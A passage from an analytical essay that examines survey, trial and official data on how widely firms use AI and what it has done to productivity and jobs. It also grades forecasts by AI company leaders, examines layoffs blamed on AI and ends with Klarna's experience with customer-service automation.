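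Census changed the question again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. The question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this used to be called AI, and gives a new list of examples. Willison wondered whether this would confuse firms, but the overall share barely changed. It also did not jump in late July, when Census made its annual switch to a new sample of firms.

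Short-term changes in the series can mislead even when the question stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use by companies with at least 250 employees seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. Willison redrew the chart in November 2026. Under the newer wording, the share of these companies using AI had risen from about 30% in February to 40.7% in early October. Because the wording changed, the new figures can't prove that the dip was a fluke, but they rule out a lasting decline.

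Census and Kent Applied also date the same survey results differently. Census uses the last day on which firms could answer, while Kent Applied uses the last day of the fortnight they were answering about. The 19.8% that Census gives for 3 May 2026 therefore appears in Kent Applied under 19 April, and Kent Applied's figure for 3 May is 19.5%.

### Why other surveys give higher figures

The Census figure counts every firm equally, however many people it employs. Suppose a town has nine shops with ten employees each and a factory with 110, and only the factory uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 55% of employees work at a firm that does. If 20 of the factory's employees use AI themselves, 10% of the town's employees do.

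In the United States, employment is even more concentrated in large firms. About 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Fewer than 1% have 250 or more, and they employ 56%. Large firms use AI more, so weighting by employment raises the adoption rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

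| Survey, late 2025 | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, each firm equal | Someone at the firm | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Census, weighted by employment | The same | The same | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | Executives | The firm uses large language models | 54% |
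| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | Executives | The firm uses any of seven technologies | 78% |

The Real-Time Population Survey asks 5,000 to 6,000 people about their use of generative AI. The question isn't limited to the past two weeks, so the results include occasional users. About 35% of workers had used generative AI at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day.

The workers' 41% is hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's 32%. If 41% of workers use AI themselves, at least 41% must work at firms where somebody uses it, and probably many more, since few firms have every employee using it. The most likely explanation is that whoever fills in the Census form doesn't know about some of this use, or doesn't think it counts as the firm's. When Census asked separately whether workers used AI in their tasks, 23% of firms said yes, including some that hadn't reported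 any use by the firm itself. Those 23% employed 41% of workers. That share matches the workers' own figure but should be higher, because it includes everyone at those firms, whether or not they use AI.

The highest rate of AI use, 78%, comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of 1,032 American executives. It gave them a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as using AI if it used any of them. The Census survey found a rate of 18%. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap is probably that the two surveys sample and weight firms differently. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, which suggests that weighting explains less of the gap than Allen thinks.

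Most of the remaining gap must come from the question asked, who answers it, or bias, all of which Allen discusses. Executives may know more about their firms than other respondents do, but they may also feel pressure to report using AI.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known figure from executives for business use of AI, 69%. This is an average of 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The Atlanta survey's own result without employment weights is also about 69%, but that figure doesn't describe the typical American firm either, because the survey is designed to include far more large firms than a random sample would.

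Allen recommends using the Census figure for the share of businesses using AI, the workers' survey for the share of people using it, and the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many people could have access to it at work. Some surveys would support a chief executive's claim that "most companies already use AI", and others would contradict it.

None of these figures measures how much a firm uses AI. Among firms in the Census data that use it, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 64% of them changed nothing about the business to use it, and that barely 1% hired anyone with AI skills. Among firms using generative AI, 85% named writing or editing documents and emails as a main use. A firm can therefore count as an adopter because an employee sometimes uses a chatbot to edit a letter.

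### Firms' plans for the next six months

Census also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in the next six months, which provides many short-term forecasts that can be checked against its own data on actual use. Allen made the first check and found that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and that the actual share at the end of June was in line with that.

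Firms' forecasts for the first half of 2026 were nearly as accurate. In the Census working paper, firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected AI use to reach 22% within six months. Use averaged about 21% across the six survey rounds from mid-May to late July 2026, and first passed 22% in the two weeks to 9 August. The firms' forecast was therefore about one point too high, while a forecast of no change from 18% would have been about three points too low.

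| When firms answered | Share expecting to use AI within six months | Share using it about six months later | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 9% | About 9% | Accurate |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | About 21% | Slightly high |
| Early April 2026 | At most 23% | 24.6% | Too low |

Firms aren't always too optimistic, as the last row shows. From December 2025 to early May 2026, the share expecting to use AI never rose above about 23%, but 24.6% were using it by early October.

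These forecasts cover only a short period and concern something that firms largely control, as did the forecasts that Tesla and Waymo got right. The total may also look more accurate than the individual plans. If 22 firms in 100 plan to use AI, only 15 of them do, and six others start without having planned to, the total of 21 is close to the forecast even though 13 firms were wrong about themselves. The two questions also don't quite match. A firm that tries AI in March and drops it by June has done what it planned, but will answer no in June.

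Executives may underestimate AI adoption over longer periods. Across the four countries in *Firm Data on AI*, 69% of firms used AI and 75% expected to use it within three years, a rise of six points. In Britain, the share of firms using AI had risen by ten points in about the previous nine months.

### What executives expect AI to do for productivity

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through surveys that central banks already ran. The American and British executives were unpaid, and survey staff had verified their identities. This reduces the risk of impostors, who are common in paid online surveys of business leaders. The executives estimated how AI had affected employment and sales per employee (a measure of productivity) at their own firms over the past three years, and how it would affect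 them over the next three.

| | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who see no effect on employment | More than 90% | 63% |
| Executives who see no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect on employment | About zero | −0.7% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |

Together, the two forecasts imply a rise in output of about 0.8%. American executives forecast the largest productivity gain, at 2.3%, compared with 1.9% in Britain and 0.9% in both Germany and Australia. The forecast fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. British executives expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

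The averages depend on how the researchers converted words into numbers. Executives chose among five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one. The researchers counted a small effect, meaning less than 5%, as 2.5%, and a large one as 7.5%. For productivity over the next three years, 25% of executives expected a small gain and 12% a large one. If the 3% or so who expected a loss all expected a small one, the average is:

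(0.25 × 2.5) + (0.12 × 7.5) − (0.03 × 2.5) ≈ 1.45%

This estimate is close to the published 1.4%. The 12% of executives who expected a large gain account for nearly two-thirds of the forecast. If a "large" gain averaged 15%, the forecast would be about 2.4%. The typical executive forecast no gain, since 60% expected no effect.

The executives' forecast of a 1.4% productivity gain over three years, or just under half a point a year, is modest by the standards of the AI industry. Yotzov and colleagues cite a lower forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, though his measure also accounts for capital. They also cite a higher one from 2023 by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who estimated that generative AI alone could add 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years.

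In January 2025, Altman suggested that agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year. By the end of the year, 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee from any kind of AI. A few firms may have seen a material change, but the typical company did not.

#### When the forecast falls due

The three-year forecast period ends between November 2028 and January 2029, depending on when each executive answered. The simplest way to grade the forecast would be to ask the same panels at that point what AI had done over the past three years and convert their answers into numbers the same way. The researchers plan to repeat the surveys twice a year, so partial results should arrive earlier.

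Asking executives to judge their own forecasts would be a weak test. Their firms' accounts will show whether sales per employee rose, but not how much of the rise came from AI. About 3,000 American employees answered the same questions in December 2025, and on average they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 0.9% and employment by 0.5% over three years. American executives expected employment to fall by 1.2%, so at least one group has the direction wrong.

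The researchers argue that executives deserve some trust because their forecasts of their own firms' growth have closely tracked actual growth a year later. But the researchers' charts show that the forecasts, while useful for predicting which firms will do better, exaggerate the differences between them. In one panel, a firm that expected sales growth ten percentage points higher than another's grew only about five points more.

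Overestimates at some firms may cancel out underestimates at others, so the average forecast for AI isn't necessarily twice as high as it should be. Executives also have years of experience forecasting sales but hardly any forecasting the effects of AI.

British executives raised their forecast of the three-year productivity gain from AI from 1.5% in early 2025 to 1.9% by the end of the year, even though nearly nine in ten had seen no effect so far. Executives might reasonably expect more as the technology improves. But if they keep forecasting a larger gain over the next three years while reporting little over the last three, they will be repeating the pattern of Musk's forecasts for driverless cars.

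### Perceived and measured gains

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, a research group that studies what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers thought it had sped them up, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points. The trial is still good evidence that people misjudge AI's help, but it was small, the programmers knew their projects well, and their tools are now nearly two years old, so it is poor evidence of how AI affects programmers today.

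METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges run from a clear speed-up to tasks taking 9% longer, so the raw results are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the gains. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI doesn't help with five of them and cuts the other five to two hours each, saving 40% of the time overall. If the programmer withholds four of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only six tasks, and the measured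 saving is eight hours in 60, or 13%.

Some programmers also couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. The trial paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

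METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the typical answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher who builds a chart in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if the chart is worth only an hour of ordinary work, the researcher has gained nothing.

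METR has several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also checked the claims of the seven people who said AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see public results from only two of them, and it is confident that both had exaggerated.

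The respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, in the same period that METR's first trial found AI slowed programmers down. They forecast that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and METR could soon compare that forecast with what the same people say then. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff polls, including the fourfold gain reported in 2026, overstate the gains because people answer in terms of speed.

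#### Evidence from company accounts

Experiments on single tasks have found clear gains, such as 15% in customer support, and writing that was 40% faster and of higher quality. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) looked for such gains in companies' accounts. They studied 13,331 listed companies around the world from 2010 to the end of 2025, using an AI model to search their earnings calls for signs that a company was actually using or investing in AI. A company counted as an adopter once it showed such signs two quarters in a row. They then compared 1,296 adopters with similar non-adopters in the same sector.

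| Adopters' annual growth compared with similar firms | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.8 points lower | 0.7 points higher (could be chance) |
| Employment | 0.3 points lower (could be chance) | 0.7 points lower |
| Revenue per employee | 1.4 points lower | 1.6 points higher (borderline) |

This is some of the best evidence so far that AI is starting to raise productivity at the firms that use it, and it comes from company accounts rather than opinions. But it is still weak. The plausible gain in revenue per employee ranges from about zero to just over three percentage points a year. Revenue per employee can also rise because a company cuts staff, and a company planning job cuts for other reasons may talk about AI at the same time. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge this weakness in their method.

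Rice and Guerrini's measure also relies on what executives say on earnings calls. Boyuan Li's study of American firms found that a company's increased talk about AI barely predicts its later hiring of AI staff. Rice and Guerrini left out vague remarks and distant plans, which should help, and their model agreed with human readers on 87% of a test sample.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), a survey of nearly 750 American executives, also found gains in labour productivity, the largest of them in finance and highly skilled services. Most of the respondents were chief financial officers, according to a column the researchers wrote for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. The executives expected the gains to strengthen in 2026, a forecast that can soon be checked. Their answers are consistent with *Firm Data on AI*, where the average past effect was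 also positive, but they are still opinions about what AI has done.

### What official productivity figures can show

US output per hour outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, reported in November in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December, raises this to 4.9%, the fastest rate since the third quarter of 2020. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%, revised up from the 2.1% first reported in the agency's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

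The 4.9% jump in productivity does not prove that AI is working. Productivity also jumped in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, partly because the pandemic cut many restaurant and shop jobs with low output per hour, which raised the average. In 2026 output may have grown quickly for many reasons, including strong demand and investment in other equipment.

Longer-term data don't make it any clearer whether AI has raised productivity. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The 0.8-point difference is about what American executives expect AI to add each year, but the faster growth began before most firms had heard of generative AI. Recent growth is also close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2%.

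The effects that executives report are also too small to see in national statistics. A gain of about 0.3% over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year, while the agency revised its estimate of annual growth for this one quarter by 0.3 points. A better test would compare industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, before and after adoption. Even that is difficult, because faster growth may have led firms to adopt AI rather than resulted from it. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms with faster productivity growth were already more likely to use AI.

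A lack of productivity growth wouldn't show that AI has failed, either. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, although more manufacturers were using AI. Nobody knows how it would have changed without AI. Gains may also come late, and some, such as better-written reports, may never appear in productivity figures.

Even if AI works well, its effect on productivity could be small. American employees used generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week in December 2025, including those who didn't use it. If each of those hours produced 25% more than an ordinary hour of work, the gain would be equivalent to 0.45 extra hours in a 40-hour week, or about 1.1%. Spread over three years, that would add less than 0.4 points a year to productivity growth, which a mild slowdown elsewhere in the economy could easily hide.

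## Predictions about jobs

Executives of ordinary firms expect AI to cut employment by about 0.7% over three years, while some leaders of AI companies have warned of losses many times larger. The boldest warnings have deadlines of 2027 or 2030. American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, so there is no sign yet of the mass unemployment that Dario Amodei described. The best evidence of harm is slower hiring of young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work.

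### The forecasts and their deadlines

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Because he said "could", this was a conditional warning, but he also accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming, which suggests he thought it fairly likely.

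No statistical agency counts entry-level white-collar jobs, so a grader would have to define them before scoring the first part of the forecast. Unemployment is much easier to score because the government publishes it every month. The American labour force numbers about 170 million, so a rise from 4% to 10% would put another 10 million people out of work. For that to happen by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 240,000 a month from late 2026. That would be a fast rise, but the unemployment rate went from 5% to 10% in less than two years after December 2007. The low rate in late 2026 is therefore much stronger evidence against the early end of Amodei's range than against the late end.

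| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Zuckerberg: Meta and others will "probably" have AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Late, though nobody defined a mid-level engineer |
| May 2025 | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2030 | Not yet due |
| May 2025 | Amodei: unemployment could reach 10% to 20% | May 2030 | Not yet due |
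| June 2025 | Altman: "whole classes of jobs going away" | None | Nobody can grade it |
| Feb 2026 | Suleyman: AI will automate most white-collar tasks | Aug 2027 | Not yet due |
| July 2026 | Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics: AI won't make unemployment noticeably higher within a year | July 2027 | Not yet due |

Altman made his forecast in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he also predicted novel insights from AI. A month later he told a Federal Reserve conference that customer support jobs would disappear entirely. He gave no date for either forecast, so nobody could hold him to a timetable. In May 2026 he said he had expected more job losses "by now".

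Suleyman's forecast could come true without many job losses. If AI took over 60% of the tasks in every job, each job would still need a person for the rest.

Amodei repeated his forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, again allowing one to five years. Counting from that date would move the deadline to January 2031, so anyone grading the forecast should use the original deadline.

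*At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs as fast* (Kahn, 2026) reports that few of the executives interviewed there agreed with Amodei. Ravi Kumar, who runs the technology services company Cognizant, said it was hiring more entry-level graduates than ever because they learn quickly and, with AI, can match more experienced staff. Raj Sharma of the accounting firm EY said AI had made it profitable to sell tax advice to mid-sized companies, a $6 billion market that EY could pursue "without firing a single employee". At the software company Salesforce, existing staff filled half of the vacancies in 2025, up from a historical average of 19%, and some support workers moved into jobs helping customers install AI.

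These executives were describing their own firms, and Kahn reports no dated forecast from any of them to compare with Amodei's. Their companies also sell AI or help customers use it, so they have reason to present it as harmless to staff. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had said a few months earlier that AI had let him cut the support department from 9,000 people to about 5,000. The executives in Davos emphasised transfers, though transfers and cuts may both have happened.

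### What Altman and Amodei said later

Altman made his Sydney concession about entry-level office jobs in a video interview with Matt Comyn, Commonwealth Bank's chief executive, on 26 May 2026. The bank's own account, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), confirms that he said he was "delighted to be wrong about that". eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* (2026) prints a fuller version, in which he added that his "intuitions were just off" and that he didn't expect the "jobs apocalypse" that some companies in the industry "advocate or talk about".

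Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, says that an experiment with AI-written messages changed Altman's mind. The bank's account doesn't support this. Altman told that story when Comyn asked how Altman's use of AI had changed, and the bank reports his remarks about jobs separately. The story may illustrate his new view, but it would be a poor reason to revise a forecast for the whole economy.

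In his August interview with David Senra, Altman said he had been wrong about speed, and he was talking mainly about companies. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected the software business to be "up for grabs right away", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. That forecast was about which firms would win customers, and it could fail even if AI were replacing many workers. In the same interview he complained about AI leaders who say that half of all jobs will go "in the next year". Amodei's forecast was much milder, since it covered only entry-level office jobs and allowed up to five years.

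Altman has conceded that the job losses are late, but he has not given up his long-term forecast. In February 2026 he expected AI's effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years, and in October he was still predicting that it would upend jobs, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*.

Amodei's position has moved back and forth, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. In May he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10%, which would expand to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. In June he was gloomier again, suggesting that lasting job losses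 might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

The May argument relies on the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of something may rise when it becomes cheaper to use. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy three times as much, seven in ten workers lose their jobs. Demand for some services could grow enough to keep employment steady, as Sharma hopes it will for tax advice, but most firms need only one set of annual accounts however cheap accounting becomes. Amodei's optimistic and pessimistic statements therefore differ mainly in how much customers will buy, and his knowledge of AI models doesn't help him predict that.

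### Why the forecasts changed

New evidence that unemployment had barely moved could explain Altman's revision, but it doesn't explain the timing very well. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab had published its finding of no significant disruption, and in February 2026 Altman was still emphasising future job losses.

Small mentions the reversal alongside OpenAI's preparations for a share sale that could value the company at $1 trillion. But Anthropic was heading for a share sale too, and Amodei's warnings became more alarming in June. Alarming forecasts can also serve a company's interests, because a warning that AI will replace millions of workers advertises how powerful it is. Critics told Amodei in 2025 that he was "just hyping it up". David Stout, who runs the AI company WebAI, writes that many other founders have predicted mass displacement because they need to justify enormous investment.

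Public hostility is the explanation with the most direct support, because Altman himself told Senra that people in the field had explained AI poorly and made it seem scary. Most likely, the lack of job losses changed what Altman believed about the near term, and the backlash affected how much he talked about the longer term. None of these explanations fits Amodei, who returned to his warning while the unemployment figures were still good and the public was still hostile.

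### What national figures show

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell, from 4.1% in October to 4%. The government counts jobs by surveying employers and unemployment by surveying households, so the two can move in opposite directions in a single month. The monthly job count also has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so November's figure is bad news but doesn't prove that a longer decline has begun.

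The Yale Budget Lab looks for something more specific than unemployment. It uses the government's household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, since a technology that destroys some kinds of work should shift people into others. The usual measure is a dissimilarity index:

dissimilarity = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of the absolute change in each one's share of employment

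If the share of an economy's workers in offices falls from 50% to 46%, while the share in factories rises from 30% to 31% and the share in care rises from 20% to 23%, the changes are 4, 1 and 3 points. The index is half their sum, or 4%, which means that 4% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

In its 2025 report, the lab compared how the mix of occupations changed after ChatGPT's release with how it changed after computers and the internet arrived in workplaces. The mix had shifted only about one percentage point more than in the internet's early years, and much of that shift had begun before ChatGPT's release. Using data up to March 2026, the lab later found no significant change in the mix or in how long people stay unemployed if they come from occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks, according to Rogelberg's *Sam Altman says the quiet part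 out loud* (2026).

McCrory reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from 18 months of Anthropic's research. Unemployment had not risen among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. There is no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue for which Claude handles every task, and people with more expertise succeed more often with it and recover better when it fails. This is hard to reconcile with his chief executive's description of AI as a general substitute for labour. McCrory acknowledged that standard economic models permit a much more extreme outcome if AI begins to automate innovation.

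His evidence has an important gap, because the government classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job and can't find office work isn't counted among the unemployed of any occupation. If AI mostly keeps newcomers from being hired, unemployment rates by occupation would be among the last statistics to show it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University studied people new to the workforce in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each by age group, from before ChatGPT's release to mid-2025, using monthly records of millions of workers held by ADP, the largest American payroll company.

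Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of software developers in that age group dropped by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate work, while employment held up where AI mostly assists them. Pay hardly changed, so firms seem to have adjusted by employing fewer people.

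*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard, supports this with different data, drawn from the online résumés and job advertisements of 285,000 American firms. Lichtinger and Hosseini counted firms as AI adopters if they had advertised for people to build AI into the business. From early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell compared with other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall in junior employment came mostly from reduced hiring and hardly at all from dismissals. McCrory also found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI.

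The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, uses surveys from late 2023 and 2024 of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and accounting. The paper links their answers to official records of pay and hours, and compares workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not.

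The study found no effect on pay or recorded hours in any occupation, with estimates precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, but little of that gain reached their pay. The study avoids the main weakness of exposure-based studies, which have to guess who uses AI. However, it covers chatbots only up to 2024, before agents could work for hours on their own, and a hiring freeze would be hard to detect from the pay of people who already have jobs.

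### How both results can be true

The 13% fall applies to a small group. If three million Americans aged 22 to 25 work in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall would remove 390,000 jobs, or about 0.24% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the country. If everyone who lost one of those jobs became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point. If they all found work in other occupations, Yale's dissimilarity index would rise by a similar amount. Either change would be too small to distinguish from normal yearly variation. The effect on unemployment would probably be even smaller, because some young people go back to university or take jobs outside offices.

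Goldman Sachs made a similar estimate, reported by Fortune in 2026, that AI was cutting 16,000 American jobs a month, or 192,000 a year. Losses of that size would barely change the unemployment rate, though they would matter a great deal to the people who lost their jobs. For unemployment to reach the 10% in Amodei's forecast by May 2030, jobs would have to disappear about 15 times as fast, with no new jobs to offset the losses.

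The low unemployment rate doesn't show that AI is harmless, and the young workers' losses don't confirm Amodei's forecast. One would expect a small early loss in the group he named if he were right, but also if AI made it harder to start a career and caused no further harm.

### Separating AI from interest rates and overhiring

The main difficulty in all this work is separating AI's effect on jobs from other changes that happened around the same time. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 4% by the end of that year, just as ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Young programmers would have had a hard time in 2023 even without ChatGPT.

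The Stanford researchers compared workers inside the same firm in the same month to separate the effect of AI from other causes of job losses. For example, a bank might employ 100 young programmers and 100 young branch staff in late 2022, then 80 programmers and 92 branch staff by mid-2025. High interest rates, weak sales or earlier overhiring at the bank would reduce both groups, so the researchers can use the fall among branch staff to estimate what would have happened to the programmers without AI. The relative decline is 1 − 80/92, or 13%, rather than the 20% fall in the number of programmers.

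The comparison is unreliable if higher interest rates hurt programmers more than branch staff at the same bank. That is plausible, because a bank can postpone a software project when borrowing becomes expensive but still has to staff its counters. However, cancelled projects should also reduce employment among experienced programmers, and theirs held up. The pattern also remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations, where overhiring had been worst.

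These checks rule out the simplest versions of the rival explanations, but firms may protect experienced staff and stop recruiting juniors in any slowdown, which would produce the same pattern without AI. Researchers could test this by checking whether juniors in these occupations suffered as much in earlier slowdowns, or whether their hiring recovers as interest rates fall. AI and an ordinary slowdown probably both contribute to the effect, but nobody has yet established how much each contributes.

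Weak hiring across the whole economy is even harder to interpret. According to revised figures, American employers added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, while output grew. Brynjolfsson argued that this gap was a sign of AI raising productivity. But immigration also fell sharply that year, and an economy with fewer new workers adds fewer jobs with or without AI.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

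Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same period of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in all of 2025.

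| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 83,387 | About 21,700 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | About 1,300 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 40% of job cuts to AI in May, 3% in October and 28% in November. These swings are too large to track how many workers AI replaced, and they depend on a few large announcements. Fortune (2025) described the firm's data as volatile even before the AI category became large. The firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for May attributed most of that month's cuts in financial technology to announcements that cited AI.

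One company may account for most of November's figure. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. According to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the states with 15,790. If these are mostly the same jobs, the statistics count a four-year plan as one month's cuts. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the figures, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, cited AI in November. The spread beyond technology companies rests on a few firms.

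The cuts blamed on AI are also small compared with ordinary turnover. They average about 13,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month. Cuts blamed on AI rose by 160% while total announced cuts fell by 41%, largely because the government had made unusually deep cuts in 2025.

Chief executives have a motive to blame layoffs on AI, because it makes them appear to be modernising, whereas citing weak sales or past overhiring would mean admitting a problem. Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", but added that some displacement was real. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, thinks companies use AI to excuse poor results that came from misjudging cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions.

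Attributing job cuts to AI can be tempting because investors may reward it. When the payments company Block announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs because of AI, its shares rose by about a fifth. Block had grown from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023, so it could have made large cuts without AI. Amazon mentioned AI when it announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025. Days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed the company's culture.

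Employers have said less about AI on official forms. Since March 2025, New York State has asked firms that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI or automation contributed. No firm ticked it in the first few months. Some may have feared bad publicity or read the question narrowly, but a company that tells shareholders AI made workers unnecessary should be able to report that to the state.

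None of this proves that most layoffs attributed to AI are fake. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI spending, in which case AI caused the layoffs even though it does none of the laid-off employees' work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible recommendation from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast that layoff plans name the work AI will change. An outsider can check a year later whether AI is doing that work or the company has hired people to do it.

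### Klarna

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats, and Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In December its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that AI could "already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do" and that the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier.

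In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that this had lowered quality. The company began recruiting human agents again, starting with a small trial in which people would work remotely and choose their hours. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

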